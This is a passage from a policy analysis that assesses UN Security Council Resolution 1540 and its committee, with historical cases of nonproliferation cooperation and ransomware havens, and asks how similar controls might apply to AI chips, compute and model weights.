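Resolution 2663 requires two comprehensive reviews of how states carry out their duties, the first before December 2027 and the second before the mandate expires. The UN 1540 Committee (2025) lists earlier comprehensive reviews in 2009, 2016 and 2022, and shorter annual reviews since 2012. At the end of December 2025, the latest annual review the Committee had logged was for 2024, which it had submitted to the Council a year earlier.

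Because the Committee works by consensus, a state can influence the wording of a review that covers its own performance. In 2022 the members negotiated intensely for more than two months after considering the first draft, arguing over the financing of proliferation, the role of the experts and how to refer to new technologies. Security Council Report describes Russia as particularly active in trying to weaken the text, and calls the final recommendations fairly general.

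Disputes elsewhere in the Council have also delayed the Committee's work. Council members normally agree on who will chair each committee by 1 January. In 2025 they took until 29 May. In 2026 they still had no agreement by 19 August, Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*. In the meantime, the country holding the Council's monthly presidency chaired every committee. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) traces this stopgap to a 2023 note, which provided for it only in January. Members appear to have agreed informally to extend it, so the 1540 Committee could have a new acting chair every month.

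The Committee could not agree on a work program for 2025 after six revisions of the draft. It adopted the 2026 program after one draft and minor changes. Laura Navalta, the British diplomat who works on the Committee's business, told UNODA that her team had balanced members' priorities and avoided subjects likely to cause disagreement. Three of the nine expert posts were vacant in July 2025, and three were vacant in March 2026. The Secretary-General appointed Luiz Carlos de Faria of Brazil as the group's new coordinator in January, but in June Navalta was still asking for the vacancies to be filled. She also said that UN staff cuts had made translation take longer.

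The Committee has nevertheless begun to prepare for the 2027 review. It agreed in December 2025 on how to conduct it, and asked states to send updated information for their matrices by the end of May 2026.

Its review timetable would be too slow for AI. Six years passed between the last two comprehensive reviews. If open-weight models stay within a year of the frontier, several generations could become free to download between global counts of national laws. An AI committee would have to update its form much more often, and under the same consensus rule, any of fifteen governments could delay an update.

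### What the 56 percent counts

The 2022 review put worldwide implementation at 56 percent, about 6 points higher than in 2016. The Stimson Center explains that this figure is the share of fields filled in across all the matrices. It does not measure how thorough the controls are or whether they work.

Suppose two countries pass the same law requiring a license to export certain chemicals. One hires and trains inspectors and prosecutes a smuggler, while the other only prints the law in its official gazette. The experts can fill the same license and penalty fields in both countries' matrices, and both countries raise the world total by the same amount.

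The figure also gives every field equal weight. A gap in the export law of a country that makes centrifuge-grade steel matters much more than the same gap in a small island state, but each counts as one empty field. A field may also change from empty to filled because an official told the Committee about a law that already existed. Some of the 6 points may therefore reflect better reporting, and the figure alone can't show how many.

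If states kept adding 6 points every six years, they would fill the last field in about 2066. This shows how slow the pace was eighteen years after the Council made these measures compulsory. It is not a forecast, since the remaining fields may be harder to fill and some may never matter much for a particular country.

Capacity differs widely between regions. UNODA reports that officials at a forum in Manila in March 2026 heard that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had passed national export control legislation. This was considerable progress over a decade, but five members still had no such legislation, and a large share of world trade passes through the region. In Albania two months later, a deputy defense minister said that people in southeastern Europe still did not understand export controls well enough. Council members generally see the greatest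 difficulties in developing countries.

The 2022 review attributed the gaps to shortages of money, technical expertise, legal frameworks and capacity to carry out the measures. This is plausible, since a country with few government lawyers has to fit these laws in among treaties, sanctions and domestic business that voters care about more. But the review relies heavily on what governments report, and a government is more likely to tell the Committee that it lacks funds than that it considers the subject unimportant. Training and equipment help only if a lack of resources is the real problem, and the Committee can do little more than write again to a government that considers the subject unimportant.

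Some gaps would remain even if every field were filled in. The Stimson Center cites a 2021 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British research body, on how North Korea keeps expanding its nuclear and missile programs. North Korea uses lawyers, accountants and other professionals to help arrange trade in dual-use goods. Financial regulations often don't cover these professionals, so a country with a good export law could still miss an accountant who set up a front company.

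### Whether it has kept weapons from anyone

The resolution was meant to keep weapons away from non-state actors, and filled fields are at best indirect evidence of that. Records of nuclear smuggling are more direct evidence. States in the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database have reported more than 4,300 incidents since 1993 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside proper control. Most involved things like lost industrial sources or contaminated scrap metal. About 350 had a confirmed or likely connection with trafficking or malicious use.

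The largest known seizures of material fit for a bomb came well before the resolution was adopted in 2004. In December 1994 Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague, when the collapse of the Soviet Union had left many stockpiles poorly guarded. The known cases since 2004 have been smaller. Georgian police caught smugglers with about 80 grams in 2006 and about 18 grams in 2010, far less than the tens of kilograms needed for a simple bomb.

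The big seizures stopped about a decade before the Council adopted Resolution 1540, so American and Russian programs to guard and consolidate Soviet stockpiles are a more obvious explanation for the improvement than the resolution. Seizures are also hard to interpret. Better border controls should catch more smugglers at first and deter some later, so either a rise or a fall could be a sign of success. The database also contains only what governments detected and chose to report.

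The clearest evidence against the resolution comes from the Islamic State, the jihadist group that held large parts of Iraq and Syria from 2014. It made chemical weapons and used them repeatedly, more than a decade after the Council had ordered every state to prevent non-state actors from doing so. Joint investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the group had used sulfur mustard, a blistering agent, in the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015 and in nearby Um Hawsh in September 2016. It also produced mustard in Iraq, where it controlled Mosul and its university's laboratories.

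A defender of the resolution can answer that it works through governments, and that Iraq's government could not protect laboratories in territory from which the Islamic State had driven it. The group's mustard agent was also crude, and the group killed far more people with guns and explosives. Trade controls may have helped keep the group from getting the ingredients for nerve agents, but investigators have not shown that they did. The case is still strong evidence that a duty on all states does not close every gap, because the duty does not reach places where the state has stopped functioning.

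The absence of a terrorist nuclear attack since 2004 shows very little about whether Resolution 1540 works. No group had carried one out before then either, and such an attack would be so difficult that there might have been none in the two decades since, even without the resolution.

Researchers also can't compare countries bound by the resolution with similar countries outside it, because the Council bound every state on the same day. They can compare states that adopted export controls early with those that adopted them late, but this would mainly explain how laws spread. To learn whether the laws stopped anyone, they would also need to know about failed attempts, and the people who made them rarely leave records.

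Comparing the years before and after 2004 presents a different problem, because much else changed at about the same time. The exposure of the Khan network frightened governments into action, and the United States pressed its trading partners to tighten their controls. In 2012 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, adopted guidance on the financing of proliferation. Singapore's law on sensitive goods took effect more than a year before the Security Council voted on the resolution. Malaysia, where a factory had made Khan's centrifuge parts, passed its Strategic Trade Act only in 2010, when it had several reasons besides the resolution to do so.

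Screening by companies also makes the resolution's effect harder to judge. DHL, whose business covers more than 220 countries and territories, told UN officials in March 2026 that it checks shipments, customers and vendors against UN, American and European Union sanctions lists. Such screening may stop a parcel in a country with no working export office, but a company that wants access to American and European markets would probably screen its parcels even without the resolution.

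The resolution seems to have helped spread laws. It gave officials in many countries a reason to draft bills and donors a reason to pay for training, and the 2022 review found that states had strengthened their prohibitions overall. Nobody knows how many weapons it kept from non-state actors. Anyone proposing the same approach for AI should promise only that it will help spread laws, unless they add a better way to measure results, such as hiring testers to regularly try to buy controlled chips or extract forbidden help from an AI model.

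### The Proliferation Security Initiative

Resolution 1540 provides no force to stop suspicious shipments at sea, so governments do this together, often through the Proliferation Security Initiative. The initiative began with eleven countries, and more than 100 states have since endorsed its principles, including Russia but not China or India. The Stimson Center describes it as a voluntary program whose membership was at first by invitation, which not everyone liked.

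A government that endorses the Proliferation Security Initiative says it will search suspicious ships in its own ports and waters, board vessels flying its own flag, and seriously consider letting others board them. These commitments are not legally binding, and the Initiative has no secretariat or budget. Participants share intelligence, hold exercises and work out in advance whose permission they would need.

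Legal limits on intercepting weapons shipments at sea inspired the scheme. In December 2002 Spanish forces, acting on American intelligence, boarded the freighter So San in the Arabian Sea and found North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. The buyer was Yemen's government, and international law gave no grounds for keeping the missiles, so the United States let the ship continue. The United States later signed agreements with eleven countries where many shipowners register their vessels, including Panama and Liberia, to speed up consent for boarding.

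The best-known success credited to the Initiative is the seizure of Khan's centrifuge parts on the BBC China in October 2003. The German government asked the owner to divert the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed the containers, so nobody had to board it at sea. Libya announced in December that it would give up its nuclear weapons program. Bush administration officials presented the seizure as a triumph for the Initiative, but John Wolf, the State Department's senior nonproliferation official at the time, later said that it was a separate operation. The same governments might well have cooperated without the Initiative.

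A boarding agreement proved useful in 2011, when an American destroyer followed the M/V Light, a ship that officials suspected of carrying North Korean missile technology to Myanmar. The ship flew the flag of Belize, which gave permission to board. The captain refused to let the Americans board, but the ship turned around and went home.

These cases show that a few willing governments can do what the Committee cannot. But the intended buyers were the governments of Yemen, Libya and Myanmar, so the cases are weak evidence about terrorists, whose purchases would probably be smaller and harder to trace. The Initiative also enforces only part of the resolution, since its members can stop a ship but can't make a parliament pass a law or a customs service hire staff.

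For AI, the same method could work against smuggled chips, which travel in crates through ports, but it would not work against stolen model weights, which a thief can send across a border over the internet.

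## When rival powers police others together

Rival powers can police others together. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, less than six years after they almost went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Russia and the United States voted together to renew the 1540 Committee's mandate the day after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. But Washington, Moscow and Beijing have each tolerated a dangerous program or gang when that helped them against a rival. Their choices seem to have depended less on how hostile relations were than on who would suffer from the danger and what stopping it would require them to give up.

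### Superpower collusion and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Diplomats usually describe the treaty as a grand bargain. States without nuclear weapons renounced them permanently, and in return gained a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. BASIC, a British security research group, describes the treaty this way and sees the bargain as under growing strain. A more cynical view is that the treaty is a cartel, in which the countries that already have the bomb keep everyone else out.

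In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) consider both views incomplete and combine them in a game-theoretic model, a mathematical account of how each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Most states in the model prefer few nuclear powers to many, so they go without the bomb as long as they expect others to do the same. A few want it regardless and have to be coerced, for instance by threatening sanctions or withdrawing military protection. A superpower that does this alone bears the whole burden, and its rival can benefit by befriending the state under pressure. If both superpowers apply pressure, neither can take advantage of the other. They still have the resources to coerce only a few states, so the arrangement also depends on most countries complying voluntarily.

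The superpowers did not always think this was worth the effort. In the late 1950s the United States chose to share some nuclear weapons and technology with its NATO allies. Coe and Vaynman think both governments changed their minds because of how their newly nuclear allies behaved. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China tested one in 1964, after falling out with Moscow.

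Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who reviewed the article in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), gives more weight to the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike American territory. The United States could spread nuclear weapons among its allies at little risk to itself while it was out of Soviet reach. Once it was vulnerable, preventing war became more important than strengthening the alliance, as the crises over Berlin and Cuba made plain. Nuti also stresses Moscow's fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to borrow the model. Rivals may cooperate only after their own allies have caused them trouble, as Coe and Vaynman's account implies, or they may first need to be able to destroy each other, as Nuti's does.

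The history of the treaty gives some support to both. Negotiators finished it while American troops were fighting in Vietnam against forces that Moscow armed. Washington had dropped a plan for a NATO fleet with jointly controlled nuclear missiles, which Moscow saw as West Germany's route to the bomb. Each superpower then pressed its clients to sign. In his introduction to *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), Francis Gavin writes that the superpowers colluded out of shared national interest and not for any noble goal. It helped that the treaty did not limit either superpower's arsenal and committed both only to negotiate.

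Coe and Vaynman tested the model against data on how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and found support for its predictions. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had doubted. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, by contrast, argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that competition between the two superpowers during the Cold War gave reluctant states ways to evade pressure, and that American non-proliferation policy became much stronger after the Soviet Union collapsed. Both accounts could be partly right, since two superpowers can cooperate against most would-be nuclear states and still compete for the few they most want as allies.

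The model has only two enforcers, and Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the 2017 forum, asked whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had. China denounced the treaty in 1968 and did not join until 1992. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warned in January 2026 that growing competition among the great powers was eroding the system that superpower cooperation had supported, and that a three-way nuclear arms race would erode it further.

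### Giving a bomb to terrorists

The treaty mainly dealt with governments, which can be located and have interests to protect. Terrorist groups create a different risk, because a hostile state might be tempted to give one a weapon, let it attack a rival and deny involvement. Fear of this was one of the main justifications for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Lieber and Press, 2013) argues that the fear is unfounded.

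Lieber and Press argue that a leader who did not care about retaliation could launch an attack directly, so giving terrorists a weapon makes sense only for a leader who expects to stay anonymous. They therefore looked at how often investigators had identified the groups behind past attacks. According to their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, investigators traced 73 percent of high-casualty attacks to the perpetrators. For attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major allied country, the figure was 97 percent.

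The investigators would then have to identify the state that armed the group. Few countries sponsor terrorism, and most groups have only one or two sponsors. A government would entrust a nuclear weapon only to a group it had worked with for years, and that long relationship makes the connection easier to find. When Lieber and Press were writing, Pakistan was the only state sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. They expected investigators to rely mostly on telephone intercepts, informants and tips from allies, and less on laboratory analysis of the debris.

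Those percentages come from conventional attacks, and they measure how often the group was identified, not how often a government's involvement was proved. The claim that the group could be traced to a government rests on argument. For nuclear weapons the argument is a good one, because a sponsor would be staking its country's survival on staying hidden.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) objects in its title that the danger goes beyond deliberate transfers. Weapons material can also be stolen. A corrupt guard does not need the government's consent, and the threat of retaliation helps only if it makes the government watch its guards more closely. Paragraph 1 of Resolution 1540, which forbids states to support non-state actors seeking these weapons, probably prohibits something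 that nuclear powers already had strong reasons not to do. The duties to secure and account for materials address theft, which is the likelier danger.

### When policing pays

A government deciding whether to act against a group on its soil has more to consider than retaliation. The inequality below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature. A state polices the group when

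H + R > C + G

H is the harm to itself that the state averts, including any retaliation, and R is reciprocity, the value of what its rival does in return. C is the cost of policing, and G is what the state gains when the group hurts its rival. The table gives each in millions of dollars a year.

| | Nuclear terrorism | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| H, harm averted at home | 1,000 | 20 |
| R, value of reciprocity | 100 | 50 |
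| C, cost of policing | 300 | 100 |
| G, gain from the rival's losses | 150 | 200 |
| H + R against C + G | 1,100 against 450 | 70 against 300 |
| Does the state police? | Yes | No |

For nuclear terrorism, suppose that without policing there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a group sets off a bomb made from stolen material. One time in four, the target is the host country and the damage is $1 trillion, so the host's expected loss is $250 million a year. Otherwise the target is the host's rival, which has an even chance of blaming the host and retaliating. Retaliation would do $2 trillion of damage, which adds $750 million a year to the expected loss. The host values the blow to its rival at $200 billion, but the expected benefit is only $150 million a year.

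In this example the state would police even if its rival did nothing in return, since 1,000 is more than 450. Retaliation matters much more, because without it H falls to 250, the left side totals 350, and the state leaves the group alone. In Lieber and Press's argument, anonymity would remove the threat of retaliation.

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A ransomware gang that attacks only foreigners does little harm to its home state, brings in foreign money, and distracts a rival. Policing the gang would take up investigators' time and deprive the state of hackers whom its intelligence agencies might want to use. To get the state to act, the rival has to offer something worth more than $230 million a year. If it offers sanctions relief worth $250 million, the state will crack down, but because the margin is only $20 million, it will stop soon after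 the offer lapses.

The inequality treats a government as one decision-maker, although an official who takes a share of the ransoms may block a policy that would benefit the country. It also covers a government's willingness to act but not its ability. Iraq had strong reasons to keep chemical weapons from the Islamic State but could not. Nobody outside a government can measure G, so an analyst can easily pick a value afterwards that explains whatever happened. The most useful cases are therefore those where one government made different choices about similar problems. Some of these involve a friendly state instead of a group at home, but the same four quantities apply.

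### South Africa and Pakistan

In early August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter that the Soviet Union had detected a nuclear test site in South Africa. Brezhnev asked the United States and other governments for "energetic efforts" to prevent the emergence of a new nuclear state, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). Moscow had little influence in South Africa, while Western governments had much more because their companies traded there and two of them supplied its nuclear industry.

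The Soviet Union was also trying to embarrass the governments it approached. The State Department cable *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977) records that Soviet diplomats privately approached Washington, London, Paris and Bonn while the news agency TASS alleged that the United States, Israel and NATO countries were helping South Africa to build the bomb. On 10 August, the acting secretary of state, Warren Christopher, sent the White House a draft reply for President Carter in *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (1977). In the draft, Carter would agree that the United States and the Soviet Union shared a "special responsibility" for preventing proliferation. He would also say that the United States had no evidence of preparations for a test, ask for the site's coordinates, and object that Moscow had gone to the press.

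American reconnaissance photographs soon showed a testing tower in the Kalahari Desert, according to a newspaper report of the time, *S.A. action eases East-West strain*. On 14 August the secretary of state told the French foreign minister that American intelligence had confirmed the Soviet claim. His message, the State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), called the United States and France South Africa's two most important nuclear suppliers and urged that they do everything possible. South Africa did not carry out the test.

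The success was temporary. Richelson recounts in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* that South Africa built six nuclear weapons during the 1980s before giving them up. American analysts had predicted in 1977 that outsiders could delay South Africa's acquisition of nuclear weapons but not prevent it. Still, two rivals had exchanged intelligence on a third country, and the better-placed one had acted on it, even while one was accusing the other of complicity.

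Washington treated Pakistan differently. It cut off aid in April 1979 over Khan's enrichment program. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the route by which American weapons reached the Afghan resistance. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, said the United States still objected to the nuclear program but "we will now set that aside for the time being". Hal Brands quotes the remark in Maddux and Macdonald's forum. Aid resumed in the early 1980s. From 1985 American law required the president to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, and presidents did so until 1990, the year after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan.

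Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, whose article the same forum reviews, argue that the United States never abandoned its opposition and kept pressing Pakistan not to test or display a weapon. Brands suspects that they overstate this, and the date certification stopped partly supports that suspicion. Carter lost little by confronting South Africa's apartheid government, with which he was already at odds, but a break with Pakistan would have endangered the war against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

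Khan later said that China gave Pakistan a bomb design and about 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in the early 1980s. China had fought a war with India in 1962, Pakistan had fought several, and India had tested a nuclear device in 1974. A nuclear-armed Pakistan would keep India occupied and seemed unlikely to threaten China. But the design spread beyond Pakistan. When Libya gave up its weapons program, it handed over bomb documents it had bought from Khan's network, some of them in Chinese.

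### American and Russian nuclear security

The United States and Russia cooperated most closely on preventing theft from Russia's own stores. As the Soviet Union fell apart in 1991, US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar won funding to help Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan secure and remove the weapons on their territory, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. From 1993 the United States also bought uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, diluted for use in power stations. Columbia University's *2025 Working Seminar* puts the total at 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium by 2013, the equivalent of 20,000 bombs. The fuel produced about a tenth of American electricity over those years, and Russia badly needed the revenue. In terms of the inequality, the United States paid for a large R.

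Presidents Bush and Putin set up the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism in July 2006. Thirteen countries adopted its principles that October, and NTI's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)* puts its eventual membership at 90. Members promised to guard nuclear material, detect smuggling, deny terrorists money and refuge, and share information. The United States and Russia chaired it together, and a new country joined only if both agreed. Much of its work consisted of exercises, such as one in 2008 in which Kazakhstan and eight other states simulated a terrorist seizure of a nuclear facility near Almaty.

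The two kinds of cooperation ended at different times. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, Congress restricted money for nuclear security work in Russia, and in December Russian officials told American officials that Russia would no longer accept help guarding most of its sites. NTI, the American organization that Nunn co-chaired, later described cooperation as "at a standstill" and published a list, by experts from both countries, of more than 50 possible joint projects. But the Global Initiative continued, and its members again chose the United States and Russia as co-chairs in June 2015. Putin sent it an encouraging message as late as June 2019, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *In the News* (2019).

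The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism stopped meeting in 2022. Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, says this was because the United States and Russia could no longer lead it together. Other countries created a Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism to replace it. Holgate says disputes between the two countries have also blocked progress in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

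These endings are hard to reconcile with the inequality, because terrorists with stolen uranium would still have threatened both countries after 2014. But the tradeoff had changed for Russia. It could by then afford its own guards, and once relations soured it had more reason to worry about what American visitors would learn at its nuclear sites. Workshops and exercises revealed much less, so both governments tolerated them for another eight years.

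Russia kept guarding its uranium after the Americans left because it had its own reasons to keep the material from Chechen militants and other enemies. But the United States lost the chance to see how well Russia was doing it. A power may therefore keep policing groups at home after cooperation collapses, while its rivals lose their means of checking.

### Russia's votes in 2022 and 2024

The Security Council renewed the 1540 Committee's mandate on 25 February 2022 (UN Security Council, *Resolution 2622 (2022)*). Russia held the Council's presidency that month. The meeting took twelve minutes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022), and the delegates who spoke argued about whether a short technical extension was enough. All fifteen members voted in favor. That evening Russia vetoed a draft resolution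 deploring its invasion of Ukraine.

Russia also voted for the ten-year renewal that November, once Mexico had dropped its annex. The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said afterwards that the Committee "remains totally relevant today" (Davenport, 2023, *UN Security Council Extends 1540 Committee*). The American delegate, Robert Wood, also welcomed the extension but regretted that one member had blocked improvements.

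By contrast, on 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of another monitoring body, the Panel of Experts that had tracked violations of UN sanctions on North Korea since 2009. The panel's published reports named ships, companies and countries. Thirteen members voted in favor of renewal and China abstained. Russia said the sanctions had lost their relevance and should have an expiry date. It was also using North Korean shells and missiles in Ukraine, in breach of sanctions it had voted for, and the panel had begun to look into the shipments. The sanctions remained in force after the panel closed at the end of April, but the Council no longer had independent experts to report on them. That October, the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up a replacement outside the UN.

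While at war in Ukraine, Russia voted to keep the 1540 Committee but vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. North Korea had become a supplier that Russia needed, and the panel could embarrass both of them. The 1540 Committee can't investigate a state on its own initiative, and Russia could block its experts at any time. The duties in Resolution 1540 also have no expiry date, so states would still have been bound by them if the Committee had lapsed. The unanimous votes of 2022 show that rival powers can preserve a body that imposes little on them, but they are much weaker evidence that those powers would accept one with the right to investigate.

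### Ransomware havens

Ransomware gangs are the closest software precedent for the groups a rule on AI would have to cover. They need no factory or rare material, and they can hurt people on another continent without leaving home. Many have operated from Russia, where they avoid trouble with the authorities mainly by sparing local victims. Their programs often check a computer's language settings and shut down if they find Russian. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so gangs that spare local victims have had little to fear unless their members travel. Some have had closer ties to the state. In 2019 the US Treasury said the leader of Evil Corp had also worked for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

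In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and shut the pipeline for several days, and filling stations ran dry. President Biden raised the subject with Putin in Geneva that June and gave him a list of sixteen kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits. The two countries' officials then began regular talks. On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced it had raided the homes of fourteen suspected members of another gang, REvil, at the request of the United States. An American official said one of the men arrested was behind the Colonial Pipeline attack.

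Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later. In April a Russian official said that Washington had closed the channel on ransomware. Russian courts eventually convicted eight of the REvil suspects, mainly over stolen payment cards, and released four of them for time already served.

The raids show that Russia was able to act. Governments that fall short on Resolution 1540 often blame a lack of money or expertise, but the FSB found these men within months of being asked. Russia's motive is less clear. That January it had more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine and was demanding security concessions from the United States, so it may have made the arrests to show Washington what cooperation could bring. The arrests may also have been the first result of a process that needed more time. In either case, Russia acted when it wanted something from Washington, and the cooperation ended when there was nothing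 left to gain.

Russia had already accepted a principle that should have covered the gangs. In 2015, experts from twenty governments, including Russia, China and the United States, agreed at the UN on eleven norms for states' use of information technology. Under one norm, a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with that technology. That December, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms.

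The norm leaves governments much room for inaction because it is voluntary and the word "knowingly" lets them plead ignorance. In law, an "internationally wrongful act" is a state's breach of its obligations, so a gang that extorts money for itself may not be committing one. A second group of experts explained in 2021 that a state aware of such activity should take reasonable steps within its means to end it, but that notice from a victim does not by itself make the state responsible.

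A binding resolution could remove the first two of these weaknesses, but it would not necessarily change much in Russia, which has had criminal laws against hacking since the 1990s. If a committee kept a matrix for ransomware, its experts could record that Russia has both a prohibition and penalties, even though Russia does not enforce them against gangs whose victims are abroad.

### Where the damage falls

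The level of hostility between rival powers does not explain why some of their joint efforts succeeded and others failed. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Vietnam War, and the Council renewed the 1540 Committee during the war in Ukraine, the largest in Europe since 1945. China helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons program while its own relations with the United States were improving.

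Rival powers kept cooperating when the danger threatened the governments that had to act and when acting did not weaken them against an enemy. The Soviet Union feared a nuclear-armed West Germany, and the United States did not much want one either. Stolen uranium could have ended up in a bomb in either capital. Cooperation mostly failed when it involved a partner that was useful against another country, such as Pakistan in the 1980s or North Korea in 2024, or gangs whose victims lived in a rival country. The exception is the loss of American access to Russian nuclear sites, where cooperation required letting a rival look inside.

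Whether rival powers cooperate therefore depends largely on what a non-state actor would do with AI. Nobody can confine an engineered pathogen to a rival's population, so a government that left a group free to make one would endanger its own people. That case resembles nuclear terrorism, although an outbreak may be harder to trace to its source. AI that finds and exploits software flaws is closer to ransomware, because the user can choose the target.

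In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, described how a haven of this kind might arise. China might restrict a powerful hacking model at home to protect its own stability, yet accept the export of open-weight versions because they would disrupt Western networks. Mallaby still thinks the United States and China both have an interest in keeping such models from criminals, and he points out that Washington made nuclear agreements with a Soviet leadership it did not trust.

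A government would also find it harder to confine attacks to foreign targets with an open-weight model than with a ransomware gang. The gangs spare Russian computers because their members live within reach of the Russian police. Someone in a third country who downloads a Chinese model has no such reason to spare China, and can remove any safeguard that its developers added to protect Chinese networks. A government that allowed the release would have to expect some attacks on its own country, which raises H. Whether H would rise enough depends on how well the country could defend its networks, and a government confident in its defenses might still accept the risk.

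## Which AI inputs states could control

Resolution 1540 applies to items that officials can count, lock up and stop at a border. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so an inspector can measure a store of it and tell whether that much is missing. No AI input is as easy to control, because some are physical goods, others are files or services, and an attacker may need very little of any of them.

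Hendrycks and colleagues compare controls on chips to controls on fissile material, protecting model weights to protecting other sensitive information, and misuse filters on AI services to screening DNA orders. The table adds rented computing power and the physical materials that a biological or chemical attacker would still need to obtain.

| Input | Who holds it | Closest parallel in weapons control | How it gets out |
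|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chipmakers, then data center owners | Enriched uranium, centrifuge parts | Smuggling through front companies |
| Rented computing power | Cloud companies | A laboratory for hire | Rental under a false name |
| Model weights | AI developers | A bomb design | Theft, leaks, open release |
| Hosted access to models | AI developers and cloud companies | Technical assistance | Fake accounts, evasion of filters, copying from answers |
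| Synthetic DNA, pathogens, toxic chemicals | Suppliers and laboratories | The same materials | Suppliers that don't screen orders |

### Advanced chips

Chips most resemble the goods that export officials already control. They are expensive and very hard to make, and far fewer countries can make a leading AI chip than can mine uranium. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. Chinese firms, led by Huawei, make rival chips in smaller numbers.

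Most of the finished chips also end up in two countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers. In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 percent of their computing performance and China about 15 percent. The dataset included only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and companies have built a great deal since, so the split is approximate. If it is even roughly right, two governments have jurisdiction over about nine-tenths of the machines that can train a frontier model, though the remaining tenth is still far more than a small group would need.

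A frontier training site can draw as much electricity as a small city and is visible by satellite. But Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Kyle Chan in the collection on non-state actors, warns that computers lack the large, distinctive footprint that makes arms control easier, and this is true of the server a criminal might use.

A state can license each export of chips, record who owns them and check that they stay where the license requires. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding geolocation to the chips' built-in software. In one version, the chip answers a coded message from a server at a known location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A smuggler who moved a chip from Malaysia to Shenzhen couldn't fake a shorter delay.

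Without such checks, smugglers have moved many chips across borders. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range is a bad sign, because nuclear accounting that was uncertain by a factor of ten would be worthless. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Its workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

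The known buyers of smuggled chips were mostly Chinese companies and institutions, so these figures are weak evidence about terrorists. But 140,000 chips would fill 17,500 eight-chip servers, and one such server can run a large open-weight model. A border control could greatly delay China's AI companies and raise their costs, yet still let through thousands of times as many chips as a small actor needs.

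American chip rules also treat China as the danger, whereas Resolution 1540 treats it as a fellow enforcer. The rules change with Washington's policy toward Beijing. Until January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would deny licenses to export the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. In May the bureau clarified that companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent need a license wherever they operate, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. China has little reason to help enforce a list that the United States also uses against it, so a joint rule against non-state actors would probably have to leave the two governments' own access to chips untouched, as Resolution 1540 did with their arsenals.

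### Rented computing power

Anyone who can't buy chips can rent them by the hour over the internet from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and many smaller firms. American export controls long restricted where chips could be sent but mostly didn't restrict who could use them remotely, so a Chinese laboratory could train a model on Nvidia chips in another country without importing any.

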